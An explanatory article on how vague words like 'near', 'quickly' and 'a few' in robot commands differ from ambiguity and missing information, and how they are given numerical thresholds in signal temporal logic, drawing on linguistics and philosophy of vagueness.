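# Vague words in task commands: how "near", "quickly" and "a few" differ from ambiguity and missing information, and how they get numbers

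## What must be settled before a command can become a formal specification?

People give robots and software agents tasks in ordinary words, such as "wait near the charger", "move quickly" or "bring a few cups". "Near", "quickly" and "a few" are graded predicates, which means they apply to a greater or lesser degree along a scale. The scale is distance for "near", time or speed for "quickly", and a count for "a few". People use such words without trouble, although nobody could name the exact distance at which "near" ends. A control program has to compare the measured distance with a specific number, and a person or a piece of software has to supply that number.

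Vagueness of this kind is only one reason a command can fail to determine a task. A command can also have two meanings or leave out something the robot needs, and one short sentence can have all three defects.

### Why translate the command at all

A formal specification is one exact way to state a task. It is written in a language with a fixed grammar and a fixed rule for deciding whether a recorded behaviour satisfies it. Much of its appeal is that behaviour can be checked against it. *Specification-Based Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bartocci, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2018) describes such specifications as replacing or complementing the tedious inspection of simulation records by eye and the test programs that engineers otherwise write case by case.

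A planner can also search for a path that satisfies the same formula, or the formula can supply the rewards in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) construct rewards from a formula so that any policy (the learned rule for choosing actions) that earns the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This guarantee covers only the formula, so if the formula sets the limit of "near" a metre too far out, a robot with a perfect score may still stop a metre too far out every time.

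*VernaCopter* (van de Laar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a small working example, a drone planner. The language model GPT-4o receives the user's command, a list of the objects in the scene and the coordinates of a box around each one. It writes a formula, and an optimizer computes the path from it. For comparison, the team also tested a planner in which a language model wrote the path directly. On the command to reach a goal while avoiding all obstacles, VernaCopter succeeded without a collision in all 50 trials, while the direct planner reached the goal in 23 of 45 and avoided collisions in 16. In a treasure hunt, where the drone had to fetch a key before a door would open, VernaCopter succeeded in all 50 trials and the direct planner reached the chest in 2 of 50.

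GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model might draw much better paths unaided, so the measured gap is probably out of date. A more important limitation is that the experiment tested no vague words. The deadline for the key was "in the first 30 seconds", and every goal was a box with known coordinates. The language model had only two spatial predicates, inside a box and outside a box. Given a command to wait near the chest, it would have had to invent a larger box, and its instructions give no guidance on how large. They do tell the model to question the user, but the suggested questions are about which objects to avoid and which region to stay in.

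An exact specification also helps a learned policy only if the policy can use it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural-Language Instructions*, replaced the English instructions of a simulated robot arm with formulas. When the policy was built on a general vision-language model, the arm completed an average of 2.685 of five consecutive subtasks from formulas, compared with 3.485 from English. Pretraining designed around formulas raised the average for formulas to 3.800. The team trained each policy only once, so chance may explain part of the 0.315 lead over English.

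Formulas of this sort can leave a threshold unstated, just as English can. Liu and colleagues use formulas with predicates such as "the drawer is closed", and the benchmark defines when a drawer counts as closed. *ReasonSTL* (2026) notes more broadly that most work on translating language into temporal logic relies on symbolic propositions, without explicit real-valued signals, physical units or numerical thresholds. Such a translator can turn "near the charger" into a proposition of the same name, and whoever programs the proposition then has to decide what distance counts as near.

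### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) makes the numbers explicit. Maler and Nickovic (2004) introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* to check recorded behaviour against requirements, and roboticists have since used it for planning and learning.

It is built on signals. A signal is a quantity, or several together, with a value at every moment over some stretch of time, such as a robot's position, its speed or its distance from a charger. A predicate tests a signal at a single moment, usually by checking whether some function of the signal is at least zero. A comparison with a threshold can be put in this form by subtraction. "The speed is at least 0.5 metres per second" becomes speed − 0.5 ≥ 0, and "the distance is at most 1 metre" becomes 1 − distance ≥ 0.

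Predicates combine through "and", "or" and "not", and through operators that refer to time. Each operator carries a time window [a,b], which counts from the moment at which one evaluates the formula. Let φ and ψ stand for any two formulas:

- **Always**, G[a,b] φ: φ holds at every moment in the window.
- **Eventually**, F[a,b] φ: φ holds at one moment in the window or more.
- **Until**, φ U[a,b] ψ: ψ holds at some moment in the window, and φ holds up to that moment. (Authors differ over whether φ must still hold at the instant when ψ begins.)

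With these rules, a formula is either true or false of a given recording. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) gives the simple example of a robot that must reach a goal within five seconds while staying in a safe region. The formula uses "and" to join two conditions. The first is that the robot is eventually in the goal between 0 and 5 seconds, and the second is that it is always in the safe region between 0 and 5 seconds.

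Operators can also be nested, in which case the inner time window moves with the moment being checked. Nenzi's lecture slides *Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) give the example of a household robot that must visit the bedroom within 15 minutes whenever it visits the kitchen. The outer "always" covers every moment of the day, and each moment the robot is in the kitchen starts its own 15-minute window.

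The nesting of time conditions is easy to get wrong, and a formula can express the wrong task even when the user has supplied the right number. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that questions the user before it writes a formula. In its worked example, if one signal exceeds 0.2 at some time between seconds 10 and 150, a second signal must decrease for the next 30 seconds. The user explains that the decrease should be 0.5 and that the 30 seconds start when the first signal first exceeds 0.2. But the printed formula treats 0.5 as a level, requiring the second signal to stay below it, and applies this to the first 30 seconds of the whole recording. This may be an error in the illustration rather than in the system.

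### The charger command

Consider the command "Go quickly to the charger and wait near it." Let c be the charger, d the greatest distance that counts as near, T the latest acceptable start of the wait, and w the length of the wait. The formula is:

F[0,T] G[0,w] (d − distance to c ≥ 0)

Read from the outside in, the formula requires that a stretch of w seconds begin at some moment between 0 and T, and that the robot stay at most d from c throughout that stretch. Engineers have long used requirements of this form. Maler and Ničković, in *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, require that within 600 time units of a trigger the absolute value of a signal drop below 1 and stay there for at least 300. Their requirement included all three numbers, whereas the charger command gives no values for T, w or d.

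The formula simplifies the command by reducing "wait" to a condition on distance alone, so a robot that circles the charger for w seconds satisfies it. Distance also needs a definition, because a charger behind a wall can be half a metre away in a straight line but a long drive away through the door.

To see how much the numbers matter, suppose a robot measures its distance from the charger once a second, starting at second 0, and records 4.0, 3.0, 2.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.4 metres.

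| d (metres) | T (seconds) | w (seconds) | Formula | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 3 | true | within 1.0 m from second 4 to second 7 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | false | within 0.75 m only at seconds 5 and 6 |
| 1.0 | 3 | 3 | false | still 1.2 m away at second 3 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 | true | within 1.5 m from second 3 onwards |
| 1.0 | 5 | 4 | false | back out to 1.4 m at second 8 |

The drive is the same in every row. Whether the deadline T is reasonable also depends on d, since the robot cannot meet a 3-second deadline when d is 1 metre but easily meets it when d is 1.5 metres. The verdict is either pass or fail, so with d at 1 metre, a robot that waits at 1.01 metres fails just as one that never left its corner does. STL also has a signed score, the robustness margin, which measures by how much a behaviour passes or fails.

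### Four unknowns, three defects

The command relates to c, d, T and w in quite different ways, although all four look like blanks in the formula and a programmer might fill them all in the same way.

If the room has two chargers, "the charger" in c could refer to either, and the speaker presumably means one of them. **A command is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct readings, one of which the speaker means.** Resolving the ambiguity requires choosing one reading. A compromise doesn't help, because a spot halfway between two distant chargers is near neither. Grammar can also make a command ambiguous. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, discuss the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". If "while avoiding A" applies only to reaching C, the robot may drive through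 A on its way to B. If it applies to the whole instruction, the robot must avoid A whether it goes to B or C. The formulas for both readings contain the same numbers, and a planner that uses the wrong formula produces behaviour that is formally correct but unwanted.

The command doesn't give w, the length of the wait. **A command is underspecified when it leaves out something the task needs.** "Wait" is compatible with ten seconds and with the whole night, and nothing in the sentence narrows that down. The missing information may not be a number. If the speaker meant "wait until I call you", the formula needs an "until" in place of the "always" with its fixed window.

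"Near", by contrast, does restrict d. In a room eight metres across, a d of 20 metres would let the robot stay wherever it happened to be, and nobody would describe that as waiting near the charger. A d of one millimetre would fail almost every robot that had parked sensibly. Between these extremes lie distances at which a competent speaker, tape measure in hand, would neither clearly apply the word nor clearly refuse it. **A word is vague when it has such borderline cases: the scale is plain, but no exact point on it separates what the word covers from what it does not.**

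Fang and colleagues use "vagueness" more broadly, for constraints that are either underspecified or imprecisely bounded, so a missing duration and the word "soon" fall into one category. This is convenient for a system that responds to both by asking the user. But it hides a difference in what the system knows before it asks, since "near" already excludes 20 metres in that room and "wait" excludes no duration.

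T is vague in the same way as d. If the number chosen for T makes the deadline too strict, the planner may find no path and the robot may do nothing. Van de Laar and colleagues report that VernaCopter sometimes fails even though a feasible path exists, and they suspect the constraints in its specifications are too restrictive.

The use of T also rests on a decision about "quickly" that the command itself does not make. The formula treats the word as a demand for early arrival. It could equally be a demand for high speed, and then a different formula is in order, with v for the robot's speed, m for the lowest speed that counts as quick, and L for some generous outer time limit:

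(v − m ≥ 0) U[0,L] G[0,w] (d − distance to c ≥ 0)

Here the robot must keep up a speed of at least m until the wait begins (a practical version would allow for setting off from rest). The same drive can satisfy one formula and violate the other. A robot that starts two metres from the charger can creep there and still be early, while one that takes a long detour at full speed arrives late. So "quickly" is ambiguous, and asking the user could settle which reading applies. T or m would still have no exact value, because "quickly" is vague on either scale. The choice between time and speed must come first, because until then there is no scale on which to look for a threshold.

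## How does vagueness differ from ambiguity and underspecification?

Intuition is enough to classify the three problems in the charger command. There are two chargers to choose from, the command gives no duration for the wait, and "near" has no exact boundary. Other commands are harder to classify, so linguists and philosophers have devised tests for them. Most of these tests are for statements, which are true or false, but they also work for a command if we test the statement that describes its success. For "go near the charger", that statement is "the robot is near the charger".

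### Borderline cases

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* explains that some cases are borderline only relative to a method. A mother may be unable to tell by looking whether her son is obese, but she can settle the question by calculating his body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) and comparing it with the cut-off of 30. In an absolute borderline case, no method of inquiry could settle the question.

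Uncertainty about whether a robot is near its charger can come from missing information or from vagueness. Suppose a sonar places the robot between 0.9 and 1.9 metres from the charger, and the user can't tell whether it is near. A laser scanner then measures the distance as 1.40 metres. If the user knows this figure and still neither calls the robot near nor denies it, a better sensor won't settle the question.

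The LibreTexts chapter *Lexical ambiguity* quotes an example from the linguist Brendan Gillon. "City" clearly applies to Montreal, with about a million inhabitants, and clearly doesn't apply to Kingsville, Ontario, with 5,716. For Red Deer (58,145) and Moose Jaw (33,593) there is no definite answer, and no further fact about either place would supply one. Facts about the speaker wouldn't either. A user who says "the charger" knows which one she means, and a user who says "wait" may know for how long. But a user who says "near" has nothing to add that would settle whether 1.40 metres counts, because, as the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce wrote in 1902, "the speaker's habits of language were indeterminate".

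Adding a third verdict, "borderline", for distances between, say, 1.0 and 1.8 metres replaces one arbitrary number with two. The borderline zone has no sharp edges either, just as twilight has no exact starting moment.

### The sorites in one-centimetre steps

Philosophers' discussion of vagueness, according to van Rooij, in *Vagueness and linguistics*, concentrates on tolerance: small changes in an object make no difference to whether a vague word applies to it. Tolerance looks harmless until one applies it many times over. The result is the sorites, an ancient paradox named after the Greek word for a heap. In a room a little over eight metres long it runs:

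- A robot 10 centimetres from the charger is near it.
- If a robot n centimetres away is near the charger, so is a robot n + 1 centimetres away.
- Therefore a robot 800 centimetres away, by the far wall, is near the charger.

The argument uses the middle premise 790 times. Its first premise is plainly true, its conclusion is plainly false and the logic is valid, so we must reject the middle premise. In classical logic, that means accepting an exact n at which a robot is near while a robot one centimetre further out is not. Few people believe the English word "near" has such a cutoff. An STL predicate does have one, and no choice of d makes the predicate tolerant.

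The argument is more convincing when the steps are small. A centimetre makes no practical difference to parking distance, but "a few cups" changes by whole cups, and going from three cups to four adds a third. A speaker is probably more willing to reject some step in the cup series, even if she can't say in advance which one.

The same argument shows how "wait" differs from "near". A robot that stays put for ten seconds has waited, and so has one that stays for eleven, and so on up to the whole night. Here the conclusion is true, so there is no paradox. ("Wait" does become doubtful for very short pauses, since half a second hardly counts.) The argument doesn't apply to "the charger", because no series of tiny steps leads from meaning the one in the kitchen to meaning the one in the hall.

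The textbook credits the linguist Christopher Kennedy with three marks of vagueness: borderline cases, little-by-little paradoxes, and statements whose truth varies with context. For example, three metres from the charger may be near in a warehouse but is not near in a bathroom. Kennedy's overview, *Ambiguity and vagueness*, locates ambiguity in the mapping between levels of representation, such as the step from a string of words to its grammatical structure. Vagueness is uncertainty about what a particular term means once that step is complete.

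### General words

"Carry the cup to the table" doesn't tell the robot which gripper to use, but "carry" is general rather than vague here, because using either gripper is clearly carrying. The textbook's other examples of general words include "cousin", which doesn't specify the person's sex. It also notes that the Mayan language Tzeltal reportedly has twenty-five verbs for "carry", including separate verbs for carrying on the head, in a spoon and with tongs. A Tzeltal speaker's choice of verb would therefore specify details that the English command leaves to the robot. Vague words, by contrast, tend to have translations that are also vague.

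Generality is common in commands and mostly useful, because it leaves the robot free to do whatever is convenient. But "carry" doesn't specify which gripper to use, much as "wait" doesn't specify how long, and no test of the sentence alone can tell generality from underspecification. The difference is whether the task needs the missing detail. If one gripper is dirty, the user cares which one the robot uses, and the same command becomes underspecified.

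In *The Vagueness of Vagueness in Noun Phrases*, Paris, El Aoud and Suchanek (2021) distinguish vagueness from missing detail with the phrase "15 adults", which doesn't identify anybody but isn't vague. According to the Stanford entry, "vague" in everyday English can also mean something close to "unusually general", as when a politician gives a vague answer. That sense may explain why Fang and colleagues count missing numbers as vagueness in ClarifySTL.

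### One sense or two?

Linguists often test whether a word has two senses by putting it in a sentence that applies it to two things at once. *Ambiguity Tests and How to Fail Them*, by Zwicky and Sadock, is the classic discussion. "They saw her duck" can be about a bird or a sudden movement. "They saw her duck, and so did Bill" still has only two interpretations, one in which everyone saw a bird and one in which everyone saw a movement. Phrases such as "so did" require the same sense in both parts of the sentence, so they rule out the crossed interpretations, in which Bill saw one thing and the others saw the other. If "her duck" were merely general, the crossed interpretations would be available.

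In "bring the light box", the word "light" is both ambiguous and vague. It is ambiguous because "The red box is light, and so is the grey one" can't describe a red box that weighs little and a grey one that is pale, except as a pun. Each sense is vague because there are borderline cases of low weight and of pale colour. "Quickly" seems to behave similarly. "The hare got to the tree quickly, at a sprint, and so did the snail, which had started beside the tree" sounds like a joke, which supports treating early arrival and high speed as separate readings.

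The crossed sentence is ordinary with "near". "The robot is near the charger, and so is the sofa" is fine when the robot is 30 centimetres away and the sofa is 1.5 metres away. The textbook makes the same observation about "tall", using the example of a tall three-year-old and his tall father, and concludes that "tall" is vague and not ambiguous.

Zwicky and Sadock's analysis shows that this result is weaker than it looks. Some English speakers use "dog" both for any canine and, more narrowly, for a male one. "I saw a dog, and so did Harold" should exclude crossed understandings, in which one person saw a male and the other a dog of either sex. But nobody can check this, because both people would still have seen a canine. The identity test always points to a lack of specification when one understanding entails the other. If "near" had two senses, "within 1 metre" and "within 2 metres", the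 sentence would still sound fine, because the robot and the sofa are both within 2 metres. The test therefore can't detect ambiguity between sharpenings of "near", or of "tall", where a height above 185 centimetres entails a height above 100.

A better test for such pairs is contradiction. If a word has a wide sense and a narrow one, a speaker can assert the wide sense and deny the narrow one in the same sentence, as in Zwicky and Sadock's "That dog isn't a dog; it's a bitch." If "near" had two such senses, it should be just as acceptable to say of a robot 1.5 metres from the charger, "It's near the charger, but it isn't near the charger." Most people hear that as either a contradiction or a roundabout way of calling the case borderline. This is evidence against separate senses, but it isn't conclusive, because experiments mentioned in the Stanford entry suggest that people are about as ready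 to say "both" of a borderline case as "neither".

The identity test can also make an unambiguous phrase look ambiguous. Zwicky and Sadock show that sarcasm, metaphor and exaggeration block crossed understandings too. For example, it's odd to say that there are about a million students in one's class and half a million people in Winnipeg, although "a million" has only one meaning. They explain that once a speaker is clearly not being literal, listeners assume that the next clause isn't literal either. "Be back in a second" is a difficult case of this kind for a system that translates commands, because it contains an exact number that the user doesn't mean.

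### What a missing boundary might be

Philosophers agree much more about the symptoms of vagueness than about what explains them. Each of their theories implies a different status for the number a programmer picks for a word like "near".

Epistemicists hold that there is an exact maximum distance that counts as near, and that vagueness is our ignorance of what it is. Timothy Williamson explains this ignorance by a margin for error. A person can know that a robot is near only if a robot very slightly further away would also be near, since otherwise she would be right by luck. On this view, a programmer who sets d to 1 metre would almost certainly be wrong, and no experiment could show the error.

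Supervaluationists hold that a vague word has many admissible sharpenings, or ways of making it precise, and that a statement is true when it is true under all of them. "The robot is near the charger" is true at 20 centimetres, false at 8 metres, and neither at 1.4 metres. "The robot is near the charger or it isn't" is true at every distance, since each sharpening makes one half of it true. On this view, the programmer's number is one permissible choice among many. The Stanford entry points out that supervaluationists have to accept "there is a last centimetre that counts as near", because that sentence is true under every sharpening, though they don't believe in any such centimetre.

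Contextualists say that the boundary of a vague word moves with the conversation, and that comparing two neighbouring cases moves it away from them. In Delia Graff Fara's version, the boundary depends on what matters to the speaker. The distance that counts as "near" when the robot must plug itself in may differ from the one that counts when it only has to stay out of a doorway, so a single fixed distance in the code would be wrong for some errands.

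(Fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false by degrees of truth, is a further option.)

### Three repairs

An engineer can see that these defects need different treatment without deciding between the theories. An ambiguous command needs somebody to choose a reading, an underspecified one needs content that its words don't contain, and a vague one needs a threshold. The distinction is more than a matter of labelling because the candidates for d are arranged quite differently from the candidates for "the charger".

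If "near" can mean within 1 metre or within 2 metres, a robot that is near by the first limit is also near by the second. Every drive that satisfies the charger formula with d at 1 therefore also satisfies it with d at 2, and the same holds for any other pair of limits, smaller to larger. The sharpenings can all be put in a single order from strict to lax, where each allows every drive that the stricter ones allow.

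Every recorded drive therefore has one critical number, the smallest d for which the formula is true. In the once-a-second recording of the robot's approach to the charger, with a deadline of 5 seconds and a wait of 3, the greatest distance in the best stretch is 0.9 metres, so the formula is true for every d from 0.9 metres upwards and false for every smaller d. A programmer who sets d to 1.0 metres when the user would have preferred 1.2 misjudges only drives whose critical number lies between 1.0 and 1.2.

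The robot can also be cautious and wait at 20 centimetres, which satisfies every reasonable sharpening of "near", so nobody has to know which one the user would have picked. For "don't park near the charger", caution means using the largest reasonable limit instead. But waiting at 20 centimetres is a problem if it blocks the socket for all the other robots.

Sharpenings can't always be put in a single order. "A few cups" has a lower and an upper limit, and neither of the sharpenings "two to four" and "three to five" contains the other, although each limit can be ordered separately. Words that draw on several qualities are harder to order. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives "good" and "intelligent" as examples, where speakers must select the relevant features and weigh them as well as set a threshold. "Drive carefully" is a command of this kind. One sharpening may be strict about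 speed and lax about clearance from walls, while another is the reverse, so somebody has to decide what to measure before there is a single scale on which to set a threshold.

The readings of an ambiguous command usually don't form such a series, and a system can handle them by keeping a list. Fushimi and colleagues built a system that does this for commands whose grammar is ambiguous. Its parser uses Combinatory Categorial Grammar, a formal account of how words combine into phrases, and keeps up to 40 of the best-scoring grammatical structures for each sentence. Fixed templates then turn each structure into a logical meaning, so that "reach" becomes "eventually" and "avoid" becomes "always not". The system converts these meanings into STL, merges equivalent formulas and adds up their scores. The user gets a short list of distinct formulas with probabilities, and could also see the path each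 would produce.

The team tried the system on twelve sentences written to exhibit the problem, so the test is a demonstration rather than a benchmark. Seven sentences had one reading, and the system returned one formula for each. The other five had fourteen readings in total by the team's count, and the system found them all. ChatGPT, prompted to list the readings of those five, found eleven. It typically went wrong by starting a time window at the wrong moment, and the team warns that ChatGPT's result depends on the prompt.

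One of the sentences asks the robot to reach B within 10 seconds and then C within 15 or D within 5, avoiding A. D may replace only C, so that the robot must still visit B, or it may replace the whole trip to B and C. A robot that avoids A and drives straight to D in four seconds satisfies only the second reading. One that avoids A and reaches B at second 9 and D at second 13 satisfies only the first. Neither reading is stricter than the other, and there are no readings in between.

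Some ambiguous commands also have nested readings. In the team's lead example, where the robot must reach B or C while avoiding A, a path that avoids A throughout also satisfies the reading in which A matters only on the way to C. A planner could make a safe choice there, just as it can with "near". The unordered pair also allows a safe choice, because going to B and then to C in time satisfies both readings. But a planner has to find such overlaps case by case, and with two distant chargers there isn't one. When the candidates are limits on a single scale, their ordering guarantees that meeting the strictest one satisfies all the rest.

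The probabilities on the list reflect the parser's preferences among grammatical structures, which may differ from what the user wants. For a command to reach B and then C while avoiding A, the system gives 99 percent to the reading in which the robot must avoid A only after reaching B. If A is a wet floor, a user would presumably want the robot to avoid it on both legs. The method doesn't try to resolve missing information or vagueness. It assumes that the sentence states its times explicitly, and the team leaves omitted times and context-dependent expressions to future work. The list also wouldn't suit "near", because every centimetre would add a candidate and the candidates wouldn't differ grammatically.

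### Is vagueness a form of ambiguity?

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines lexical vagueness as a form of ambiguity, because a vague expression can be interpreted in many more precise ways. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher David Lewis similarly described vagueness as hyper-ambiguity, in which a single word stands for many precise concepts that closely resemble each other. On this account, "near" means "within 100 centimetres" and also "within 101", and setting a threshold is just choosing a reading. This is hard to fault mathematically, since a vague command and an ambiguous one both correspond to a set of candidate formulas.

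The best reply is that a user asked which charger she meant can report what she had in mind when she spoke. If she is asked whether "near" meant 100 centimetres or 101, she has no earlier intention to report. According to the Stanford entry, a speaker has the discretion to declare that by "child" she meant offspring, but she can't make the word literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. A user giving a command can still say "let's call it one metre", but she is then making a decision about her own errand, and she may choose 1.2 metres tomorrow without changing her view of what "near" means. A system that stores her answer as the meaning of "near" will apply it to errands for which she never intended it.

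People are also more likely to retract or hedge a statement when they learn that it describes a borderline case than when they learn that one of its words is ambiguous. Someone who has said that the robot is near the charger won't take it back on learning that "charger" can also mean a cavalry horse. But she probably will take it back, or at least hedge, if she learns that the robot's distance of 1.4 metres is a borderline case of "near".

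The objection is still right that one vague word can have many precise interpretations. The encyclopedia adds, however, that these interpretations lie close together, like "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", while the meanings of an ambiguous word like "bat" are usually far apart. Anyone who accepts that and still calls vagueness ambiguity needs to divide ambiguity into two kinds, one where a system picks from a list and one where it sets a number.

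### Is a missing threshold just missing content?

To requirements engineers, who write down what a system must do so that other people can build and test it, the distinction may seem to make no practical difference. "Stop near the charger" lacks the number a test needs, so the requirement is incomplete, just like one that omits the duration of the wait. The theory of meaning offers some support for this view. The Open Encyclopedia analyses "tall" as "whose height exceeds t", with t as an open parameter. Paris and colleagues insist that vagueness differs from underspecification, yet they say that in scalar vagueness (the kind found in "tall") an *unspecified* threshold decides the truth value. Parametric STL, the version of the logic in which some numbers can be unknowns, treats the limit for "near" and the length of the wait the same way, as unknowns.

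"Near" rules out many possible values for what it leaves unspecified, while "wait" rules out hardly any. But this is a difference of degree, so an engineer could answer that both words leave information missing and "near" just leaves less.

A stronger reply is that adding content doesn't remove vagueness. Suppose the user explains as fully as she can that she means near for a vacuum cleaner in this room, measured along the floor, so that it can dock before the battery runs out. She will still hesitate over some distances. The Stanford entry makes this point about "tall". Specifying a comparison class, such as eighteenth-century French men, settles what the word means on that occasion but leaves borderline cases among those men. Adding "for ten minutes" to "wait", however, supplies the missing duration. The user can also supply it with a vague phrase such as "for a while", which suggests that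 underspecification and vagueness are different defects.

The consequences of a wrong value also differ. If a system assumes ten seconds when the user meant "until I call you", it has failed her completely, but if it assumes 1.0 metre where she would have said 1.1, she would not consider it a mistake.

The objection is still partly right, because a limit for "near", like a duration, has to come from outside the sentence, and the same question to the user can obtain either. The comparison class is often missing information too, since a drone told to land "near the airport" may have no indication whether the distance should be in metres or kilometres. Part of what seems to be the vagueness of "near" is therefore underspecification, and goes away when somebody supplies the setting. There is also practical precedent for keeping the categories apart. Paris and colleagues cite work on railway requirements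 that treats vagueness as a separate quality defect and searches for it with hand-written patterns and lists of phrases.

### Commands that combine defects

Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) say in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction* that roboticists have paid less attention to vagueness than to ambiguity. They find that researchers define all three terms inconsistently, and that vagueness is "often overlooked" or treated as part of one of the other two. They know of only one earlier study of service robots, from 2006, that treats the three separately. They say KnowNo, for example, a well-known framework in which a robot asks for help when its planner is unsure, covers ambiguity and uncertainty but not vagueness. They base these judgements on reading the literature, without a systematic count.

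Vague language is common. Paris and colleagues examined 2,457 noun phrases from the opening summaries of 30 of Wikipedia's best articles and judged 26 percent of them vague. Their criteria were broad (a plural without a number, such as "government bodies", usually qualified), and the percentage may be different for household commands.

Sun and colleagues' scheme reserves "uncertainty" for what the robot doesn't know, "vagueness" for concepts with indeterminate boundaries and "ambiguity" for expressions with several interpretations. They illustrate it with commands, including these:

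| Command | Their diagnosis | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up the toy car from under the table | uncertainty | the robot can't see whether the car is there |
| Pick up the apple on the table | ambiguity | there are several apples |
| Clean this table thoroughly | vagueness | "thoroughly" has no precise limit |
| Move closer to the table | vagueness and ambiguity | how close, and which table? |
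| Bring me the small box from the other room later | all three | "later" is vague, the box and the room are ambiguous, and the surroundings may change |

The scheme has no separate category for underspecification. It classes incomplete information partly as uncertainty and partly as what Sun and colleagues call epistemic vagueness, so a missing duration could be either.

The linguists' tests would also reclassify some of the examples. "Closer", unlike "close", has a sharp boundary, which is the robot's present distance from the table. Even a move of one millimetre towards the table counts as closer, so no sorites paradox arises. The command is missing content, namely how far to move, unless the user meant "noticeably closer", which is vague. Another example, the command to deliver a glass "to another room", was classed as ambiguous because there are many rooms. But "the glass is in another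 room, and so is the plate" is acceptable when the two are in different rooms, so the phrase is general. Either any other room will do, or the user has one in mind and hasn't said which.

These corrections affect what the robot should do next. For "another room", it should find out whether the user cares which room, and if she doesn't, it can go to any other room. For "closer", it needs a distance to travel, and a threshold for "close" wouldn't help if the robot is already within it. For "the small box", it doesn't need a size limit if the other room contains exactly two boxes of different sizes, because it can take the smaller one.

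## How do people decide what counts as "near", "quickly" or "a few"?

A robot told to fetch "the small box" can take the smaller of two, but if there is one box, or ten, it has to judge each against a standard of "small" that the command doesn't state. Linguists and psychologists have studied where people get this standard and have measured it for some words, mostly adjectives of size and adverbs of time.

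### A scale and a threshold

Degree semantics, a common linguistic analysis of graded predicates, has two steps. The word first maps a thing to a point on a scale, and the sentence then compares that point with a threshold. Franke (2018), in *Gradable adjectives, vagueness & context-dependence*, gives the condition under which "Hans is tall" is true:

θ < height(Hans)

Here θ is the threshold for "tall", which context supplies. For "near", the threshold is a maximum rather than a minimum. "The robot is near the charger" is true when the distance between them is at most θ, so θ corresponds to d in the charger formula.

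Sometimes the rest of the sentence fixes the threshold. Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention*, give the examples "two meters long", "longer than this knife" and "too long to fit in the rack". Similar phrases in commands include "within a metre of the charger" and "near enough to plug in". The second doesn't contain a number, but a robot can work one out from the length of its cable.

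Without such help, the threshold has to come from context, which usually doesn't settle it completely. Xiang and colleagues contrast graded words with other words that depend on context. When a ranger at the Indiana Dunes State Park asks "Are you a resident?", both parties know she means a resident of Indiana. A graded word has borderline cases even when both parties know everything about the context.

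### Comparison classes

Context matters largely because it supplies a comparison class, the set of things against which people judge whether a word applies. An online course chapter on vagueness uses the example of "expensive", which has a different threshold for a sweater than for a laptop. In the chapter's survey data on expected prices, the likeliest price for a laptop was about 17 times that for a sweater, so no single threshold for "expensive" would work for both.

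Listeners often have to infer the comparison class as well. If someone says that John is a gymnast and that he is tall, people tend to take "tall" to mean tall for a gymnast, and may conclude that he is short compared with people in general. If John is a basketball player, they tend to take it to mean tall for a person. The course chapter describes a model by Tessler and colleagues (2017) in which the listener uses what she knows about the heights of each group to infer both John's height and the comparison class together.

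A warehouse robot has the same problem with "near the charger". "Near" might be relative to the distances within one aisle or within the whole building. If the robot is already in the right aisle, it would already count as near by the building's scale, and the command would be nearly pointless. That is a reason to prefer the aisle's scale.

### "Full" and "empty" need less context

Words like "near", "tall" and "long" are relative, because their thresholds depend on the comparison class. "Full", "empty", "straight" and "closed" are absolute, because in some uses their threshold is the end of the scale. In Franke's examples, "Joe is pretty short, but he's tall for a jockey" is fine, but "This door is pretty open, but it's closed for a sliding door" is very odd.

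A second test uses modifiers. "Completely" needs a scale with a maximum, so we can say "completely empty" but not "completely long". "Slightly" needs a minimum, so a pole can be slightly bent but not slightly long, unless the speaker means slightly too long. "Near" behaves like "long" on both tests, even though distance has an end point at zero, because the robot can be near the charger without touching it.

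Absolute words such as "empty" are easier to turn into a formula. "Make sure the bin is empty" suggests a limit of zero items, whatever the size of the bin. But absolute words still depend somewhat on context. Xiang and colleagues describe a theatre owner who complains to a band's manager that the theatre was empty, although a few seats were occupied. He would be wrong to say the same to a detective asking whether a murder suspect was in the audience. A robot that checks whether a room is empty before locking it needs to meet the detective's standard.

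### From a step to a curve

The mathematician Émile Borel rejected fixed thresholds for vague words in 1907. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he held that asking whether a word like "heap" applies is a badly put question if it demands a yes or a no, and he proposed smooth curves instead of a jump in agreement from nobody to everybody. A fixed threshold would produce such a jump at one point on the scale. If "tall" meant at least 180 centimetres, everybody should deny that a man of 179.9 is tall and agree that a man of 180 is.

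The variable-threshold model produces such a curve. It keeps the comparison with a threshold but lets the threshold vary. The Open Encyclopedia gives an example for "tall" in which the thresholds follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 180 centimetres and a standard deviation of 5. A person of height h counts as tall whenever the threshold is at or below h, so the probability is

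P(tall | h) = P(θ ≤ h) = Φ((h − 180) / 5)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of x. The result is an S-shaped curve:

| Height (cm) | Probability of counting as tall |
|---|---|
| 170 | 0.02 |
| 175 | 0.16 |
| 180 | 0.50 |
| 185 | 0.84 |
| 190 | 0.98 |

For "near" the curve falls with distance, because a distance s counts as near whenever the threshold is at least s.

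This model also explains why each step of a sorites argument seems true. Even at the steepest part of the curve, the chance that the threshold lies within a given centimetre is only about 8 percent. Each premise of the form "if this person is tall, so is someone a centimetre shorter" is therefore at least about 92 percent likely to be true. But over the forty steps from 200 centimetres down to 160, the chances add up to near certainty that one step crosses the threshold.

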